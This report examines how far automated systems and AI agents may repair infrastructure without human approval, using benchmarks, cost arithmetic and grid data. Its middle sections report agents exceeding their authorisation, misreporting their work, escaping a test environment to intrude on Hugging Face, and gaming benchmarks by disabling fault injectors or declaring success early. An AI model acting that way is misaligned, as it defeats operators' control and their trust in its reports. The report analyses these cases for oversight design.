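| 5 | System | System | System | System | System |

The telecom scale is closer to the 2000 model, since it follows the stages of a decision. At level 2, for example, the network carries out every change but people still decide on all of them. The metro scale follows the jobs that drivers and other staff used to do. On both scales a higher number means that people do less. This is useful for comparing suppliers, but readers can learn little from it about any particular action. 3GPP gives decisions that people have reviewed priority over conflicting ones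 that the system has generated, at every level.

A metro's grade of automation leaves out much of the detail about what its trains may do without asking. On a grade 4 metro, a train must brake by itself when it detects an obstacle, but the Office of Rail and Road says it should move again only after an authorised person has recorded the suspected cause, how staff resolved it, and that it is safe to continue. The regulator also wants a train with an obstructed door to stay put, even if control room staff order it to move.

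Some systems are also allowed to do less than they can. London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987, runs at roughly grade 3 although it is technically capable of grade 4. In telecoms, IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks*, a survey with the industry group TM Forum, found that only 6 percent of operators placed themselves at level 4 in 2025, and the average was 1.9. These figures are rough because they are self-assessments and IBM sells automation to operators. An executive at the French operator Orange told the researchers that the company chooses a level for each domain and sees no sense in forcing level 4 everywhere.

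*From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues against using a single maturity scale. It treats a system's ability to draw conclusions, its ability to check them and its permission to act on them as three separate matters. A language model might diagnose a fault correctly even though nobody can check its proposed repair in advance. Better diagnosis would raise the model's score on a maturity scale but would not be a reason to let it make the repair.

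### Four tests for each action

To decide whether the system may take an action without asking, an operator can consider how fast harm grows while the system waits for a person, whether anyone can undo the action, how far its effects reach, and whether software can check that it worked.

Waiting for approval includes the time somebody needs to wake up, read the evidence and reply. There is plenty of time for this if a disk will fill in six hours, but none if a train is approaching an obstacle.

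Undoing an action means reversing its consequences as well as its settings. An engineer can restore a router's old configuration in seconds, but that does not reconnect the calls the router dropped. An action's reach, which engineers call its blast radius, depends on what else is happening. Restarting one of the shop's ten servers is harmless, but restarting all ten within a minute causes an outage.

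The automatic check has to measure the result people wanted. Suppose the shop's software blocks all visitors from one country because it suspects an attack. Traffic falls and the servers recover whether or not the attack was real, so the software will record a success even if it has turned away thousands of customers.

The table applies the tests to four actions in the hypothetical web shop.

| Action | Harm while waiting | Undoing it | Reach | Automatic check | Authority |
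|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a dead server | Grows by the minute | Easy | One server in ten | Test order | Act, then report |
| Return to last week's software | Grows by the minute | Possible, unless stored data has changed | Every customer | Error rate, but not missing features | Act on one server, ask about the rest |
| Block a country's traffic | Grows by the second | Possible, but lost sales stay lost | Every customer there | Misleading | Block for ten minutes, then ask |
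| Delete old orders to free space | Slight for hours | Impossible without a backup | Anyone with an old order | None for records needed later | Always ask |

In the two middle rows the tests conflict, because waiting and making a mistake are both harmful. An operator can often resolve this by letting the system take a small or temporary step on its own and requiring approval for the rest. The metro's rule on obstacles does this, and so do trading limits on exchanges, which stop orders automatically and leave people to decide what happens next. Stopping has drawbacks too, though, especially for passengers in a tunnel.

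### What approval costs and what it buys

Some of these judgements can be expressed as arithmetic. In an invented example, an outage costs $10,000 a minute and a person takes 12 minutes to approve a repair, so asking for approval costs $120,000. Three percent of the repairs the system proposes are wrong, and a reviewer catches 80 percent of those.

Over 1,000 such outages, the system proposes 30 wrong repairs. The reviewer stops 24 of them and misses six. The waiting costs $120 million in total, so each of the 24 catches has to prevent at least $5 million of damage to justify it. The same sum for a single repair is:

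Break-even damage = cost of waiting ÷ (share of repairs that are wrong × share of those caught)

= $120,000 ÷ (0.03 × 0.80) = $5 million

Damage here means the harm that a wrong repair adds to the outage already under way. If a mistaken restart costs $50,000, the system should restart the server without asking. If the proposed repair could destroy the order database at a cost of $20 million, the system should ask first, even though that means waiting 12 minutes.

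The result depends heavily on how good the reviewer is:

| Wrong repairs caught | Catches per 1,000 outages | Asking pays if a wrong repair costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 30 | $4 million |
| 80 percent | 24 | $5 million |
| 50 percent | 15 | $8 million |
| 10 percent | 3 | $40 million |
| 0 percent | 0 | Asking never pays |

A reviewer who approves everything still costs the company $120,000 an outage and gives no protection. This may be worse than having no reviewer, because the company will have a record of a person agreeing to every repair. A team needs to measure its catch rate to know which row of the table applies to it. It can do this by adding some deliberately wrong proposals to the queue, with a safeguard that prevents them from being carried out.

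The cost of waiting matters just as much. If the fault costs only $100 a minute, asking costs $1,200 and is worthwhile only if a wrong repair would do more than $50,000 of damage. Reviewers also reject some good repairs. If this reviewer rejects 5 percent of them, and each rejection adds 30 minutes to the outage, the break-even figure in the original example rises from $5 million to about $5.6 million.

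A fast automatic check can be worthwhile even if it misses many errors. A program that takes ten seconds and catches half of the wrong repairs costs about $1,700 an outage, so it pays for itself once a wrong repair costs more than about $111,000. The check also weakens the case for a human reviewer afterwards, because fewer errors remain. If the reviewer still caught 80 percent of the remaining errors, requiring approval would pay for itself only if a wrong repair cost more than $10 million.

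The calculation uses averages, so an operator may reasonably require approval well below the break-even point when one mistake could ruin the company or kill somebody. The 3 percent also has to be the error rate for the specific action, since a system that is nearly always right about restarts may be much less reliable about databases.

### How an action earns authority

Operators rarely know that error rate when they start using a new system. One answer is to give the system little authority at first and extend it as evidence accumulates. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes such a design for the networks that connect a large cloud provider's data centres. Malik, who works in Microsoft's Azure networking group, reports that the system is in production.

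Four AI agents divide the work. One classifies the incident, and another plans the repair, including the conditions for success and for giving up. A third carries the plan out, and the last checks the result, watches for a relapse and reverses the change if the check fails. The design has five levels of authority:

| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 0, advisory | Suggest an action for a person to carry out |
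| 1, supervised | Act after a person approves |
| 2, monitored | Act alone, with a person reviewing the action afterwards |
| 3, autonomous | Act without human involvement in approved categories of incident |
| 4, self-improving | Refine its own procedures in the light of results |

To move up a level, the agent has to meet set thresholds for a minimum period on five measures: how many incidents it resolves correctly without help, how long they take to resolve, how many of its actions were unnecessary or incorrect, how often it has to reverse a change, and how often people overrule it. Demotion is automatic. If failures in one category of incident pass a limit within a set time, the agent drops to a lower level for that category only. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can drop to only giving advice.

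Whatever its level, the agent works within separate limits. It has permissions for particular devices, and caps on how often it may act and how many devices it may affect at once. Before each repair, software estimates which customers would be harmed if the repair went wrong. It also checks whether there is enough spare equipment to cover for the device and whether other work in progress would add to the disruption. If the estimated impact is too wide, the software blocks the repair and refers the decision to a person.

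Under Malik's promotion rules, careless supervision at level 1 can help an agent gain authority. A reviewer who approves everything never overrules the agent, which improves one of the figures used to decide on promotion. Rare faults also provide too few repairs to judge the agent by. An agent that gets one repair in 100 wrong still has about a one in twenty chance of getting 300 in a row right, so even a perfect run of that length is only fairly good evidence that it does better. If a fault happens once a month, 300 repairs would take 25 years. Operators therefore have to test repairs for rare faults in simulation or keep a person involved.

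Level 4 raises a different problem, because an agent that rewrites its procedure is no longer using the one it was promoted for. A cautious operator would return each revised procedure to a lower level until it had its own track record.

Malik says the system resolves over 90 percent of well-understood incidents without human help, and that resolution times have fallen from hours to minutes. Malik also reports that the system acted unnecessarily in under 5 percent of cases, with no visible effect on customers, and that no action affected more of the infrastructure than the software had predicted.

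These claims come from the system's builder, with no outside check, comparison group or count of incidents. The count matters because a spotless record would mean much more over 100,000 repairs than over 100. The agents handle familiar faults and leave unusual ones to engineers, so comparing their speed with that of people is fair only if both had the same kinds of incident. Most importantly for the break-even calculation, the 5 percent figure covers needless repairs but not cases where the network needed a repair and the agent chose the wrong one. An operator would most want to know how often that happens.

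The general approach is spreading, at least within Microsoft. QCon AI's *Supercomputers and AI Agents for Self-Remediation at Azure High Performance Computing* (2026), the announcement of a talk planned for December, lists graduated autonomy and closed action sets among the safeguards for agents that repair AI supercomputers. A closed action set limits the agent to a fixed list of actions, so it is feasible to apply the four tests to each one.

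### Whether AI agents stay within their authority

Levels of authority only help if the agent respects them, and recent evidence is discouraging. In September 2026 Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

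The fault seems to be connected with an improvement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, and that Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope. This balance matters for repair work because an operator wants an agent to keep trying when its first remedy fails, but not to try to get around a refused permission.

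The model also gave less reliable accounts of what it had done. This is a serious problem when the agent acts first and a person reviews the action later, as at Malik's level 2. The reviewer needs a log from the servers and network devices, because the agent's summary may leave out the action that went wrong.

The public evidence is thin. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original report did not name. Without knowing how often the model overstepped, or on what tasks, an operator can't put a figure into the break-even formula. OpenAI also never released the model, and nobody has shown that agents now repairing networks overstep at a similar rate. Still, the finding means operators can't safely assume that a more capable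 model will be more obedient.

### Instructions and enforced permissions

An operator can limit an agent by giving it an instruction, such as "do not delete customer records", or by giving it a database account without permission to delete anything. An instruction works only if the agent interprets it as intended and follows it throughout a long task. Account permissions block the deletion whatever the agent has concluded, so an operator should use them to prevent any action that they cannot tolerate.

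Zhang and colleagues base their proposed architecture on the same distinction. The language model writes a proposal, and separate software verifies it, checks that it is authorised and executes it. In the web shop, the agent might submit a request to restart server 4. A small program holding the only credentials would check that restarts are on the permitted list, that no other server is down, and that the agent has not already restarted three servers in the past hour. If the action needs a person's approval, the program should run exactly what that person approved, so that the agent cannot change the plan afterwards. The agent must also not be able to edit the list of permitted actions.

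Permissions are usually too coarse to allow sensible restarts while blocking foolish ones, so the agent still needs written instructions for matters of judgement. They can also leave an indirect route open. For example, an agent that cannot delete records but can edit a server's start-up script may be able to make the server delete them. Part of the dispute over an Amazon Web Services outage involving the company's coding agent, Kiro, is whether the agent's permissions were too broad.

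OpenAI's agents have also got past enforced limits. Digital Trends reports that one agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions during a training run. In a larger incident in July, agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These incidents show that a barrier needs monitoring as well as good design, although the agents were not repairing infrastructure. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face intrusion until a week later, and has since monitored its agents more closely and isolated its test environments more strictly.

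## Detecting faults and finding their cause

A self-managing system can respond only to faults it detects, and detection can be slow. OpenAI, for example, went a week without noticing the Hugging Face intrusion. Diagnosis comes next and is usually harder. If an online shop's pages load slowly, the cause could be a database, a network link or yesterday's software release, and each needs a different repair.

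### What a system can observe about itself

Most online services collect four kinds of evidence. Metrics are numbers recorded at regular intervals, such as memory in use or requests per second. They take little space to store and show that something has changed, but engineers cannot tell from a rising error count why requests are failing. Logs are messages that programs write as they work, for example that a payment failed because a certificate had expired. They give more detail, but only about events that a programmer thought to record.

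A trace follows one request through every service that handles it and records how long each service took. If a checkout takes four seconds, its trace might show that the request waited 3.8 seconds for the stock database. A health check is a test request, like the one the web shop's monitoring program sends to every server.

The same readings can look healthy or alarming depending on how people summarise them. If 98 of every 100 pages load in 0.2 seconds and the other two take ten seconds, the average is about 0.4 seconds, which looks fine. Engineers therefore also watch the 99th percentile, the time within which 99 percent of pages load, which here is ten seconds.

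### Fixed thresholds and learned baselines

A monitoring program also needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. The simplest is a fixed threshold, such as more than 2 percent of requests failing. Anyone can predict when this rule will trigger, but one number rarely suits every hour of the day. If the web shop receives 1,000 requests a second at midday and 50 at three in the morning, an alarm for traffic below 400 would go off every night. Lowering the threshold to 30 would prevent this, but the shop could then lose 90 percent of its midday traffic without an alarm.

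A learned baseline avoids this by using past readings to estimate the normal value for each hour of the week and how much it usually varies. If about 1,000 requests is normal at midday, the program would then raise an alarm at 400. But a sale or a public holiday can look like a fault, and a slow decline can come to look normal. If pages take 1 percent longer each week and the baseline keeps adjusting, they will take about two-thirds longer after a year without triggering an alarm.

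Operators can use both fixed thresholds and baselines. A fixed threshold suits anything they have promised to users, such as loading 95 percent of pages within two seconds, because the promise stays the same all day. Baselines are more useful for quantities like traffic, which have no single correct value.

### Components that pass their checks and fail their users

A health check tests only what the test request uses. A server in the web shop that has lost its connection to the payment service could still return the front page promptly while failing every checkout. Engineers call this a gray failure. The load balancer would keep sending customers to this server, and might send more if it favours the least busy one, since failing a checkout takes less work than completing it.

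A test order would catch the broken checkout, but more thorough checks like this can also cause working pages to go offline. All ten servers depend on the same payment service, so if it stops, all ten fail the test. A program that removes any server that fails would then take the whole shop offline.

Faults in quality are harder still to detect, because the component completes its task but does it badly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently worsened its Claude models' answers between August and early September 2025. Users complained early in August, but the company could not easily tell their reports from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company's privacy practices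 also made the reports harder to investigate.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate check produces many false alarms if a system runs it often enough. In an invented example, a program checks 10,000 components every minute, or 14.4 million checks a day. One check in 10,000 wrongly reports a fault, which produces 1,440 false alarms a day. If five real faults occur and the program catches 99 percent of them, it raises about five true alarms, so only about one alarm in 290 is real.

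An engineer who spent one minute on each alarm would need 24 hours to review one day's alarms, and in practice people start to ignore them. The problem is real, but figures for its size often come from companies that sell a remedy. In *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, Stevens (2026) quotes an executive at NeuBird AI who says that some customers were receiving millions of alerts a day when they signed on, and that one had a 900-person chat channel just for sorting incidents.

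Operators can reduce false alarms by waiting for several failed checks in a row. If the errors are independent, meaning that one false result makes the next no more likely, the effect is dramatic:

| Failed checks in a row | False alarms | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,440 a day | None |
| 2 | About one a week | One minute |
| 3 | About one in 190 years | Two minutes |

The delay matters for a fault that does harm within seconds, and the rule also misses faults that come and go within two minutes.

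The bigger difficulty is that errors are often not independent. Suppose a faulty network switch cuts the monitoring program off from 100 healthy components for five minutes. All 100 fail three checks in a row, so only about one alarm in 21 that day is real. A slow monitoring server, a wrong clock or a mistake in the check would have a similar effect, because each would persist from one check to the next and affect many components at once. Automation that acts on such alarms can do serious damage, and health checks at Amazon Web Services have removed working capacity.

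A better test uses evidence that is unlikely to fail for the same reason. The program could test the components from a second network, or check whether customers are still completing orders. If a hundred components stop answering while sales continue as usual, the fault is probably in the monitoring.

### Why the cause is harder to find than the symptom

The cause of a fault is hard to find partly because failures spread along dependencies. If the stock database slows down, product pages wait for it, the waiting pages use up the web servers' connections, and customers can no longer open the front page. The most noticeable alarm is three steps away from the fault. An engineer can trace the problem back with a map of which services depend on which, but the map may not show that two otherwise unrelated services share a physical machine.

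Failures can also overlap. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, deliberately introduced a stream of faults into three demonstration applications. In these applications, 39, 76 and 47 percent of alerts could have come from more than one of the faults active at the time. The tests averaged about six active faults at once, so alerts should be less ambiguous in ordinary operation, but a serious outage can make them similarly hard to trace.

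Recent changes are a natural place to look for the cause of a fault. Tian and colleagues cite an earlier study of a large cloud service in which bugs in code and configuration accounted for 39.5 percent of severe incidents. But when changes are frequent, an incident can easily follow one by coincidence. If a company releases 48 changes a day at regular intervals, every incident will begin within half an hour of a change, whether or not that change contributed to it. The number of changes is likely to grow. In *AI in SRE*, Google engineers Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues write that organisations are aiming to use AI coding assistants to raise productivity up to fourfold, and that manual operations are struggling to keep up.

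Logs have a similar weakness, because they record which events happened together but only sometimes record why. When the stock database slows down, every service that uses it logs timeouts, and the busiest service logs the most. The order of events does not reliably identify the cause either, because with one reading a minute, two failures ten seconds apart can appear simultaneous.

An experiment gives stronger evidence of a fault's cause than reading alone. If an engineer suspects this morning's release, they can put the previous version back on one of the shop's ten servers. If errors stop on that server but continue on the other nine, the release is very probably to blame. If errors continue on all ten, the engineer has ruled out the release at little risk to customers.

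### How researchers test AI agents

Researchers test AI agents by breaking a working system on purpose, so the researchers already know the cause of the fault. Several benchmarks of this kind cover site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Their criteria for success differ considerably.

AIOpsLab and ITBench test agents on live applications. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIOpsLab accepts a repair if every service is up afterwards, while ITBench accepts one if the alert clears. In OpenRCA, agents instead receive recorded data from 335 failures and only have to locate the root cause.

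The tests on live systems have had loopholes. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) points out that in AIOpsLab and ITBench an agent could find the program injecting the fault and switch it off. It also cites a finding that restarting components until the alert cleared would "solve" 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems without fixing the defect.

SREGym, a benchmark by Clark and colleagues, has 90 problems. They inject defects, such as a wrong port number or failing disk reads, rather than symptoms, such as a stopped process. In some runs they also add brief disturbances unrelated to the main fault. The agent writes a diagnosis, and a language model grades it on nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether it names the component where the fault began rather than one affected by it. A diagnosis must score at least seven-ninths to pass. In a sample of 100 diagnoses, these grades agreed with a human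 expert's 95 percent of the time.

*ITBench-AA* (2026), from Artificial Analysis and IBM, is a successor to ITBench for agents that only read data. It has 59 tasks, each a snapshot of an incident with its alerts, logs, traces and measurements. In one, customers could not reach a shop's front end because a network rule blocked its traffic. An agent that misses any true cause scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of the causes it names that are correct, so an agent that names the only true cause and one wrong one scores 50 percent.

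### What the agents can diagnose

Jha et al. reported in *ITBench* that agents resolved just 11.4 percent of the benchmark's reliability scenarios in 2025. Agents have improved a great deal since. In May 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, correctly diagnosed 76.5 percent of the 34 problems that Clark and colleagues took from AIOpsLab and ITBench for SREGym. The scoring differs, so the two figures do not measure the size of the improvement, but simple faults in a quiet system are now fairly easy for agents.

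The agents did much worse on 13 problems of kinds missing from older benchmarks. Codex's diagnosis rate fell to 25.6 percent. The rate for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fell from 74.5 to 38.5 percent with the model Sonnet 4.6. In one problem, some disk reads failed. The agents tested on it blamed the application's error handling, and none proposed examining the disk. Other problems involved an overload that sustained itself after its trigger had gone. Agents found the faulty setting in the application but never identified both of the components whose interaction kept the overload going.

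Noise lowered the rate of correct diagnosis for every combination of agent and model. Claude Code's rate across all 90 problems fell from 72.6 to 62.6 percent. Clark and colleagues found that agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault, and that some then dismissed evidence of the real cause because it did not fit. Results for small groups of problems are less certain. On the 13 new problems, Claude Code did better with noise, at 51.3 percent, but this may be chance because there were only 39 attempts.

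Longer investigations do not reliably produce better diagnoses. When ITBench-AA launched in May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30 percent, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46 percent. Long investigations tended to add suspected causes, including the fault-injection tool itself. Claude Opus 4.7 led at launch with 47 percent. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2 percent, ahead of Step 5 Preview with 55.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5. An attempt scores zero if it misses any cause and at most 100 percent otherwise, so GPT-5.6 Sol must have found every cause in at least 56 percent of its attempts.

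A correct diagnosis can also be a lucky guess. Fu and colleagues cite the benchmark Cloud-OpsBench, where diagnoses scored 0.76 for accuracy but only 0.38 for how fully the evidence supported them. *DataTrace* (2026) describes a similar finding from OpenRCA 2.0, the successor to OpenRCA, where many correct diagnoses were not grounded in the evidence. An engineer reading such a diagnosis can't easily tell whether to trust it. A successful repair doesn't prove the diagnosis was right. In SREGym, agents with the wrong diagnosis still fixed the problem 22 to 62 percent of the time, sometimes because a familiar remedy happened to work.

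### Many faults at once, and knowing when one is over

In a test closer to a difficult working day, Tian and colleagues injected about 60 faults in an hour and started the agent every two minutes with the full history of alerts. They did not tell it when a fault began. Each fault was worth one point, split equally among linking it to the right alerts, locating it, and repairing it while it was still active. An agent got credit for a later stage only if it had completed the earlier ones.

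The best of the ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. It used ordinary rules to group the alerts, then called a language model, Kimi K2.5, once per round to diagnose and plan. A fixed set of rules with no language model came second with 33.5. Claude Code and Codex scored between 8 and 21. No method repaired more than 2.4 percent of the faults in time.

The gap suggests that ordinary software is well suited to sorting alerts. It does not show that rules are better than the best agents now available, because Tian and colleagues used cheaper models and kept each run under $8. As faults accumulated, most of the agents wrote more incident reports without taking many more actions. One agent did better in runs with only five or ten faults, although those runs also differed in other ways.

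Incident-Arena, from October 2026, tests newer models. Fu and colleagues broke three realistic business applications in 20 ways and graded the repaired system rather than the written diagnosis. Customer traffic continued during the test, and a repair had to survive a restart or a repeat of the trigger. The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting, passed about 64 percent of the time.

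Agents usually found where to start quickly, taking a median of 3.3 minutes to reach their first correct action. They had more trouble recognising when the fault was over. They took every action in the reference solution in 1,638 attempts, but 672 of these still failed. Of those failures, 340 occurred only because the agent declared success before the service had recovered, for example while a backlog of work remained. In others, the agent spoiled a correct repair by making further changes. Longer reasoning helped little. Moving from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest raised the average pass rate of eight models from 39.2 to 43.8 percent and more than doubled the cost.

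| Test | What the agent has to do | Best result | Model and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab and ITBench problems in SREGym | Diagnose one fault, usually a simple one | 76.5% | GPT-5.4, May 2026 |
| SREGym, all problems without noise | Diagnose faults at several levels of the system | 72.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, May 2026 |
| ITBench-AA | Name all the causes, and nothing else, from recorded data | 56.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol, November 2026 |
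| SRE-Marathon | Sort, locate and repair overlapping faults | 41.3 out of 100 | Kimi K2.5 with alert-grouping rules, September 2026 |
| Incident-Arena | Restore a live application without side effects | About 64% | GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 |

### What engineers report

Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, uses Claude to help keep Claude running. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the QCon conference in London in March 2026, Palcuie (2026) described models as superhuman at reading logs and traces but weak at separating causes from correlations.

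Press accounts of the talk give an example of each. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Uses Claude for Its Own Incident Response* describes a New Year's Eve incident in which users received server errors and Claude Opus 4.5 found an unhandled exception, an error the program had no instructions for dealing with. According to daily.dev, Claude also mistook a broken cache for a shortage of capacity. The cache stores intermediate results so that the model does not have to recompute them. Without it, each request takes more work, and the servers look just as they would with too many customers. An engineer who believed the diagnosis would have added machines and left the cache broken.

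Palcuie also found that Claude wrote readable but shallow post-incident reports and lacked the knowledge people build up about a system over years. He did not think the weakness was permanent. Briefly reports that he pointed to his team's vacancies as proof that Claude could not yet do the job, but said many of his colleagues would not be surprised if it could in future.

Another Anthropic account, *Claude on call*, is more favourable. In it, an engineer describes being told late one evening that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. He asked Claude, which found that they had disappeared when somebody switched on a feature that morning. Anthropic sells Claude and chose this example, so it is weak evidence of how often the agent succeeds. It does fit the pattern in Palcuie's talk, because one change had one visible effect and the correlation led to the right answer. The broken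 cache was harder because two explanations fitted the same readings.

One engineer's experience with a model from late 2025 isn't enough to show how current models behave. But Clark and colleagues saw much the same error in controlled tests with somewhat newer models, when agents blamed the application for a failing disk. The ITBench-AA scores suggest that diagnosis has improved since then but is still not dependable.

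### Faults that nobody thought to inject

Researchers can inject only failures they have thought of and can reproduce. Tian and colleagues accepted a fault into their catalogue only if it produced the intended failure and the system recovered after they removed it. A fair test needs this rule, but the rule excludes rare faults that disappear before anyone can study them. They also chose types of fault in proportion to how often each had occurred at a large cloud service, so the common types affect the score most. The fall in performance on SREGym's 13 new problems suggests that skill at common faults may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

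A test system is also young and fairly small. The three applications in SRE-Marathon have 11, 20 and 41 services, and none has old workarounds that only a few employees know about. The test could therefore greatly overstate how well an agent without such knowledge would perform in a real company.

Benchmarks also rarely test how agents handle false alarms, because nearly every task contains a fault. Of the 13 benchmarks that Fu and colleagues compare, only ORCA-bench has a full set of cases where nothing is wrong, though AIOpsLab has some. Suppose an agent investigates every alarm in the earlier example with 10,000 components, correctly diagnoses 75 percent of real faults, and invents a cause for 5 percent of false alarms. It would score 75 percent on a benchmark containing only real faults, but in operation it would produce about four correct diagnoses and 72 invented ones each day.

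Operators can get better evidence by having the agent diagnose each of their own alarms, including the false ones, before engineers reach their own conclusion, and then comparing the two. The rarest failures will provide few cases to compare, so engineers should still check the agent's evidence themselves.

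## Carrying out repairs automatically

A system can often restore service before anyone knows what caused the fault. If one machine keeps producing errors, software can move its work to another and leave the first for an engineer to examine later. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a design for AI agents that repair cloud services, therefore allows the search for the root cause to wait until service is back. The repair still has to suit the type of fault, because the wrong repair wastes time and can cause a second failure.

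### Five repairs and the faults they suit

| Repair | What it does | Faults it suits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | Stops a program and starts it again with a clean memory | A program that has frozen or slowly used up its memory | A wrong setting or faulty code is still there afterwards |
| Replacement | Moves the work to another machine | Failing hardware | The new machine may copy the fault from a bad template |
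| Rollback | Returns to an earlier version of the software or settings | A fault that arrived with a recent change | The old version may not be able to read newer data |
| Rerouting | Sends traffic or power around the broken part | A cut cable, a fallen line, a lost data centre | The other route may already be nearly full |
| Reconfiguration | Changes a setting, such as a limit on connections | A setting that is wrong or out of date | Somebody has to know which setting to change |

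Restarting a program is usually the first repair to try because it takes little effort and almost no diagnosis. It also erases the program's memory, which may hold the best evidence of the fault. If a memory leak makes the web shop's program run out of memory every eight days, automatic restarts can keep the shop open for years without anyone fixing the leak.

In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Babu and Agrawal (2026) measured how much it helps to match the repair to the fault. They worked with AI agents that use software tools, rather than with infrastructure, and introduced faults into 100 tasks. Their program classified each failure and chose a response, such as waiting and retrying after a timeout or replacing stale data with fresh data. It completed 98.8 percent of the tasks, compared with 94.5 percent for repeating the failed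 step and 93.8 percent for planning the whole task again.

With only one repair attempt allowed, the figures were 94.0, 85.3 and 88.2 percent, so a good choice mattered most when retries were limited. The faults were simulated, and the same researchers designed both the faults and the program that classified them. The advantage could easily be smaller for faults that fit none of their classes.

### Declaring the result instead of the steps

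Kubernetes uses desired-state control to keep a chosen number of copies of a program running. The operator declares the desired state, such as ten copies of a shop's program, all running version 5. Kubernetes repeatedly compares this declaration with the actual state and acts to remove any difference. If the operator changes the declaration to version 6, Kubernetes replaces the copies a few at a time until they all match.

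Unlike a list of instructions, a desired-state controller can respond to a difference regardless of its cause. A script that starts a server when it receives a crash message will do nothing if the message gets lost. A desired-state controller can miss the crash and still detect that there are nine copies at its next comparison. It can also stop halfway through a repair and later continue from whatever state the system is in. Chen and colleagues list several other large cloud platforms built on the same principle, including Google's Borg and Amazon's ECS.

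The weakness is that the controller compares the system only with the declaration, so it will enforce a declaration that is wrong. The mistyped goal that shut down nine of the shop's ten servers was an obvious case. In a less obvious one, everything runs but users still get errors. One fault in Chen and colleagues' tests was a declaration with the wrong port (a numbered address for a program on a machine) for the part of a social network that handles mentions of other users. Every component matched its declaration, so Kubernetes had nothing to correct. Restarting the components would have left the traffic going to the wrong port, so somebody had to change the declaration.

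Many companies keep their declarations in a shared file store and have software reapply them automatically. If an engineer corrects the port on the running system but forgets to update the file, the software will restore the wrong port the next time it compares the two.

Operators can reduce the risk by previewing a change before applying it and by limiting how much one change may remove. A limit of two of the shop's servers per hour would have stopped the mistyped goal. It would also slow down an operator who wanted a smaller system, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff. Neither measure would catch the wrong port, which shows up only in a test that uses the service as a customer would.

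### Restoring power around a fault

City power networks repair themselves mostly by rerouting power, and utilities have measured the results for more than a decade. A feeder is a line that carries power from a substation to several neighbourhoods. When a tree falls on a feeder, a circuit breaker at the substation cuts the current and everyone on the line loses power.

Sensors along the line detect the surge of current flowing into the fault. On a simple feeder, the fault lies just beyond the last sensor that detected the surge. Software opens the switches on both sides of that section to isolate it. It then closes the breaker again to restore power to the sections nearer the substation, and closes a normally open switch to supply the sections beyond the fault from a neighbouring feeder. Crews still have to remove the tree and repair the line.

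Suppose a feeder serves 2,000 customers in four equal sections, a fault occurs in the second section, and the repair takes 90 minutes. If all the customers wait for the crew to finish, the outage totals 2,000 × 90 = 180,000 customer-minutes. If software isolates the faulty section and restores the other three within a minute, the total is 500 × 90 + 1,500 × 1 = 46,500, a cut of 74 percent. The table adds two less favourable versions of this invented example.

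| What happens | Customer-minutes lost | Customers out for more than five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone waits for the repair | 180,000 | 2,000 |
| Software restores three sections in one minute | 46,500 | 500 |
| A person confirms the plan first, so restoration takes six minutes | 54,000 | 2,000 |
| Software acts in one minute, but the neighbouring feeder has room for only one section | 91,000 | 1,000 |

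The best public measurements are in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014), which covers 266 operations at five utilities between April 2013 and March 2014. Compared with estimates of what would have happened without it, the technology reduced the number of customers interrupted by 45 percent and the total minutes of interruption across all customers by 51 percent. These cuts are much smaller than 74 percent and closer to the table's last row. Neighbouring feeders do not always have spare capacity, and operators and crews can restore some customers before the repair ends even without automation.

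The report also separates fully automatic switching from switching that an operator had to confirm:

| | Fewer customers interrupted | Fewer customer-minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic | 55% | 53% |
| Confirmed by an operator | 35% | 47% |

Requiring a person to confirm switching seems to have greatly increased the number of customers officially counted as losing power, while adding little to the total time without power. American utilities count only interruptions of five minutes or longer. Automatic switching usually takes less than a minute, but confirmed switching can take five minutes or more, so even a short delay can bring many customers into the count. The comparison is rough because different utilities used the two methods on different networks.

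The report's headline savings, about 270,000 customers and 38 million customer-minutes, are harder to rely on. The savings in its own tables add up to about 208,000 customers and 18 million customer-minutes, and the total without the technology is only about 36 million customer-minutes, which is less than the headline saving. The percentages match the tables, so they are safer to use.

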